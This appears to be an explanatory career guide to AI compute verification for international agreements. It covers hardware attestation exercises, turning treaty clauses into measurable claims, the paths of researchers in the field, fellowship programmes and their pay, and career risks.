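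For *hardware security*, the minimum is to understand how a chip checks its software at start-up, where its keys are, and what someone with physical access could do to it. Ruiloba Portilla explains that a root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but also harder to repair or update. He also covers the standard vocabulary, which can confuse people who come from treaty work. In attestation standards, the "verifier" is the component that checks the evidence and the "relying party" is the person or organisation that depends on the result, though an inspectorate might be both.

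A practical test is to rent a server with a GPU in confidential mode, request an attestation report and check it against an independent copy of Nvidia's root certificate. A colleague can then use test keys from an imaginary manufacturer to prepare four bad reports:

1. One answers yesterday's random number instead of today's.
2. One has a firmware hash that somebody changed after the chip signed it.
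3. One relies on a certificate that the manufacturer has revoked.
4. One describes false software but has a valid signature, because an attacker copied the chip's key.

The learner should reject the first three. The fourth will pass every check, and the learner has to explain why and suggest other evidence that might expose it, such as a record from a network tap. Someone who can only reject the first three can operate the software but may trust it too much.

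For *policy* work, an engineer should know what the parties to an agreement declare, what inspectors can demand to see, and what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is a convenient start because it covers three types of nuclear agreement and their implications for AI. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, is a longer treatment. Laura Rockwood, who co-wrote that report, also taught at IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* in July 2025, which lists 11 days of teaching, including sessions on arms control and on how inspectors monitor nuclear fuel.

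The test is to turn a treaty clause into a measurable claim. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, has sample rules to practise on. One would require governments to approve AI systems before anyone deploys them, even inside the company that made them. A first attempt might be: "In March, every answer produced by the declared chips at this site came from a model whose hash was on the approved list."

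That sentence is measurable, but the engineer should notice two gaps. The rule covers whole AI systems, including the software around a model, but a lab could give an approved model dangerous new tools without changing the model's hash. The rule also covers internal use, but a tap at the edge of the data centre would miss answers that never leave the building. The engineer therefore needs a hash of the surrounding software and some evidence from inside the site. A claim about this site also doesn't cover chips elsewhere.

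Some clauses are hard to turn into claims that can be checked. Another sample rule would keep certain AI systems out of high-stakes decisions, but no signal on a chip shows how much is at stake. Rules about physical hardware are easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest pointing cameras at the chips to check that nobody adds, removes or alters any, and a beginner could write that claim in an afternoon.

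Arms-control specialists face the opposite problem, because engineers need answers they can build into a system. The working paper includes questions for them about what procedure could separate a technical fault from cheating to both sides' satisfaction, and how much secret computing would defeat a treaty. An engineer couldn't use an answer such as "a significant amount" to choose how many records to sample.

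### How some people entered the field

Cankaya trained as a physicist. His MIRI biography, *Naci Cankaya*, lists a master's degree from RWTH Aachen University, followed by research on AI hardware and its supply chains with Aaron Scher at SPAR and Mauricio Baker at MATS, two mentoring programmes for newcomers. Scher had co-written MIRI's 2024 report on treaty verification, and Cankaya is now a researcher at MIRI. He led the team that designed the network tap, although his biography doesn't mention a job as a network engineer.

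Greg Kollmer took a more entrepreneurial route. As an engineering graduate student at Columbia University, he helped develop wireless sensors for early warning of landslides, according to MATS. He later co-founded Lucid Computing with Kristian Rönn, who had studied mathematics, philosophy and computer science, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and started another company, Normative. Landslide monitoring and AI verification both require trustworthy measurements from unattended equipment, but AI verification also has to account for people trying to falsify them.

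Daniel Reuter came to the field from machine learning. He co-wrote two of the 2025 papers on replaying a model's answers, and by 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed him as a research affiliate of its hardware lab. Replay and hardware are closely connected because hardware rounding limits how exactly anyone can replay an answer.

Baker established himself as a policy researcher before moving towards technical training. He wrote his study of nuclear verification at Stanford University in 2023 and was first author on RAND's 2025 working paper on AI agreements. He has since become a doctoral affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance Programme*. Aidan O'Gara, first author on one of the main papers on hardware-enabled mechanisms, is also a doctoral affiliate there.

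Edward Ifft is the kind of veteran requested in Cankaya's list, although he isn't known for work on AI. According to the European Leadership Network's *Edward Ifft*, he is a physicist who joined the US State Department and took part in the SALT arms talks early in his career. He later represented the department in the START negotiations and became deputy director of the agency that carried out inspections. He also inspected military sites in the former Soviet Union, which makes him one of the few people who have both negotiated inspection rules and worked under them.

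Younger arms-control researchers have begun to move into AI verification. In April 2026, four alumni of a youth disarmament forum joined an online research sprint on arms control and AI. The resulting paper, *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), compared types of inspection and recommended starting with bilateral oversight, in which a government oversees an AI lab, while laying the groundwork for multilateral institutions. A sprint is too short to settle which approach is best, but it gives participants work to show employers.

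Ideas have also moved from cryptography into arms control. Princeton University's *Research Statement* (2024) describes a researcher's proposal to use zero-knowledge proofs to convince an inspector that a nuclear warhead is real without revealing its design. Someone who knows that work would recognise the same problem in a data centre.

These biographies cover only people who found a place in the field, so they can't show how often each route fails. They do suggest that a degree in AI verification isn't necessary. Cankaya's and Baker's careers also show how much depends on a few mentors, since Baker supervised Cankaya at MATS and Cankaya's paper built on Baker's framework.

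### Programmes for newcomers

MATS is the largest of the full-time programmes with available alumni figures. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* counts 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That share isn't all due to the programme, because MATS chooses applicants who were already likely to enter the field, and it doesn't show how many work on verification. Participants get a computing budget, which is up to $16,000 a month for technical projects.

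Lucid Computing has offered a group of projects at MATS. Its suggested projects included attacking confidential computing using physical access to the machine and testing proofs of a chip's location under real network conditions. MATS accepts technical researchers with no machine learning experience and specifically invites policy applicants who know national security or nuclear policy.

After the main MATS programme, participants can apply for another six to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed. A year pays about $92,000, which is below MIRI's range for a researcher but enough to support someone while they finish a substantial prototype or paper. MATS moved to three rounds a year in 2026, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, so applicants who miss one deadline no longer have to wait a year for the next.

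SPAR suits people who can't leave a job or degree. It accepts people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, and its *Research program for AI risks* lists hardware-enabled governance among its subjects. At the minimum of five hours a week, a three-month project takes about 65 hours, compared with about 480 for a full-time MATS project. The spring 2026 round had about 21 security projects, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*, but that category also covered cyber risks and the protection of model weights.

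The *Hardware Assurance Programme*, listed on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, is the course closest to this subject and also the shortest. The listing describes six days in Cambridge on tamper-evident enclosures, attestation and inference verification, with experts from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and industry. Twenty participants present their projects at the end and can seek up to $10,000 to continue. The description is AI-generated, so the details are worth confirming with the organisers. Six days isn't long enough to learn chip security, but an engineer could use a week's holiday to find out whether the work is appealing.

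Cambridge also hosts the ERA:AI Fellowship, which has a technical governance track that includes hardware-enabled verification. ERA's *About the Fellowship* says the written application takes about two hours and that roughly the top 20% of applicants get an interview. The best participants can stay for six months or more. The winter dates overlap with those of MATS, so nobody can do both in the same season.

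The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers a route into policy work without a traditional research project. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* places people on projects that GovAI or its partners propose. In summer 2026 the partners included the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Past participants have organised events, managed policy projects and designed training for policymakers, which is useful experience for coordinating jobs in verification.

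Oxford's doctoral studentships take much longer. Each student has one technical supervisor and one from governance, policy or law, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG?*. Students can propose a project to the computer science or engineering department, or enter through a centre for autonomous systems, where they first take a year of advanced technical courses. The taught year is the better choice for someone who knows what they want to verify but doesn't yet have the technical skills to do it. According to TSG Lab, the usual deadline is early December for engineering and mid-January for the centre.

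| Programme | Dates | Length | Pay | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, winter | 19 January to 10 April 2027; applications closed 6 September 2026 | 12 weeks, full-time | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Research project |
| MATS, autumn | 28 September to 4 December 2026 | 10 weeks, full-time | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Research project |
| SPAR | Latest listed round: spring 2026 | Three months, 5–20 hours a week | Not stated | Project, presented at a demonstration day |
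| Hardware Assurance Programme | Applications closed 7 June 2026 | Six days | £1,500, plus travel, food and accommodation | Project presentation |
| ERA:AI Fellowship | 18 January to 26 March 2027; applications closed 13 September 2026 | 10 weeks, full-time | £10,000, plus travel and some meals | Research project |
| GovAI, applied track | Winter 2027 | Not stated | Not stated | Project for GovAI or a partner |
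| Oxford studentship | Main deadline for the 2026 cycle: 2 December 2025 | Four years on the autonomous-systems route | Fees and a stipend | Doctorate |

The minimum stipend for a British research-council studentship was about £20,780 for the 2025–26 academic year. If Oxford pays a similar amount, ERA pays nearly half a doctoral student's annual income for ten weeks' work. The doctorate offers far more security, although its funding also has an end date. Good Ventures records a four-year grant of about $5.4 million, awarded in March 2025, to create the Oxford programme. Someone who started a four-year doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish in 2031, about two years after the grant ends, so applicants have good reason to ask whether Oxford has already set aside the money for their whole degree.

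Ruiloba Portilla's project on security standards, from SPAR's autumn 2025 round, shows what a trainee can finish part-time. He reviewed about 20 ways to verify AI agreements, from security features inside chips to financial audits and staff interviews, and recorded the main weakness of each. He then explained secure start-up and attestation in enough detail for a policy reader to follow. The paper brings together material scattered across technical standards, and think tanks use this kind of analysis. However, much of the survey restates earlier research, and the paper doesn't include an experiment or a new mechanism. An engineer with the same three months might do better to build a small demonstration, because employers such as Amodo mainly need people who can make things work.

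### Career risks and transferable skills

The programmes could easily train more people than the field can employ. The Hardware Assurance Programme's 20 participants would fill about half of the field's specialised posts if there are 39, and would outnumber the posts if there are 14. Those estimates are rough and some participants will already have jobs, but newcomers can't count on finding a post. A project that also interests employers outside the field is safer than one that only a treaty inspectorate would want.

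Newcomers may also spend years on temporary contracts. A person who did a three-month SPAR project, a MATS fellowship with a year's extension and then a two-year research post would go about three and a half years without a permanent job. This is common in academic science but a bigger sacrifice for a chip engineer who could have a permanent job in industry.

Chipmakers could also take over much of the work. Nvidia already controls attestation on its own chips and requires some customers to use its tracking software. If it adds better location checks, a start-up that sells them may lose its market. The start-up's engineers would probably find other work, perhaps at Nvidia. The risk to the field is greater than the risk to their careers, because a treaty needs people who can examine Nvidia's claims and who aren't paid by Nvidia.

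A government may later turn an engineer's reporting tool into a means of control. IFP notes that the same mechanisms could also enforce limits on training and restrict a chip's use by location. But verification could also help expose abuses, such as a government secretly using AI to identify protesters. Before accepting a job, an engineer can ask whether the device can block work or only report it, who can change its rules, and whether outsiders will be able to inspect the design. If the employer can't answer, the engineer will have little influence over how others use the device.

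Many of the skills are also useful elsewhere, which helps offset these risks. Cloud companies need people who understand attestation, key management and secure start-up, whatever happens to AI treaties. Governments are interested too. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, asks how AI clusters could prove that they run approved hardware, firmware, software and model weights, and includes formal methods among the possible approaches. In its response, the Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC), an industry body, argues for basing AI security on hardware-enforced trust. Its members sell such products, so its support isn't independent evidence that the products work, but it does show where employers are likely to be.

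Engineers who work on network taps can also work on military networks or at trading firms, which use FPGAs for similar reasons, including speed and resistance to supply-chain attacks. Engineers can design an FPGA's circuit after the chip is made, so an attacker in the factory can't easily sabotage it. Cryptographers can move to companies that use zero-knowledge proofs for other purposes. Machine-learning engineers who know why two GPUs give different answers can help any company that serves models to customers.

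Policy specialists who know export law have more jobs to choose from than those who know only about future AI treaties, because chipmakers and their resellers already have export rules to follow and the Commerce Department already enforces them.
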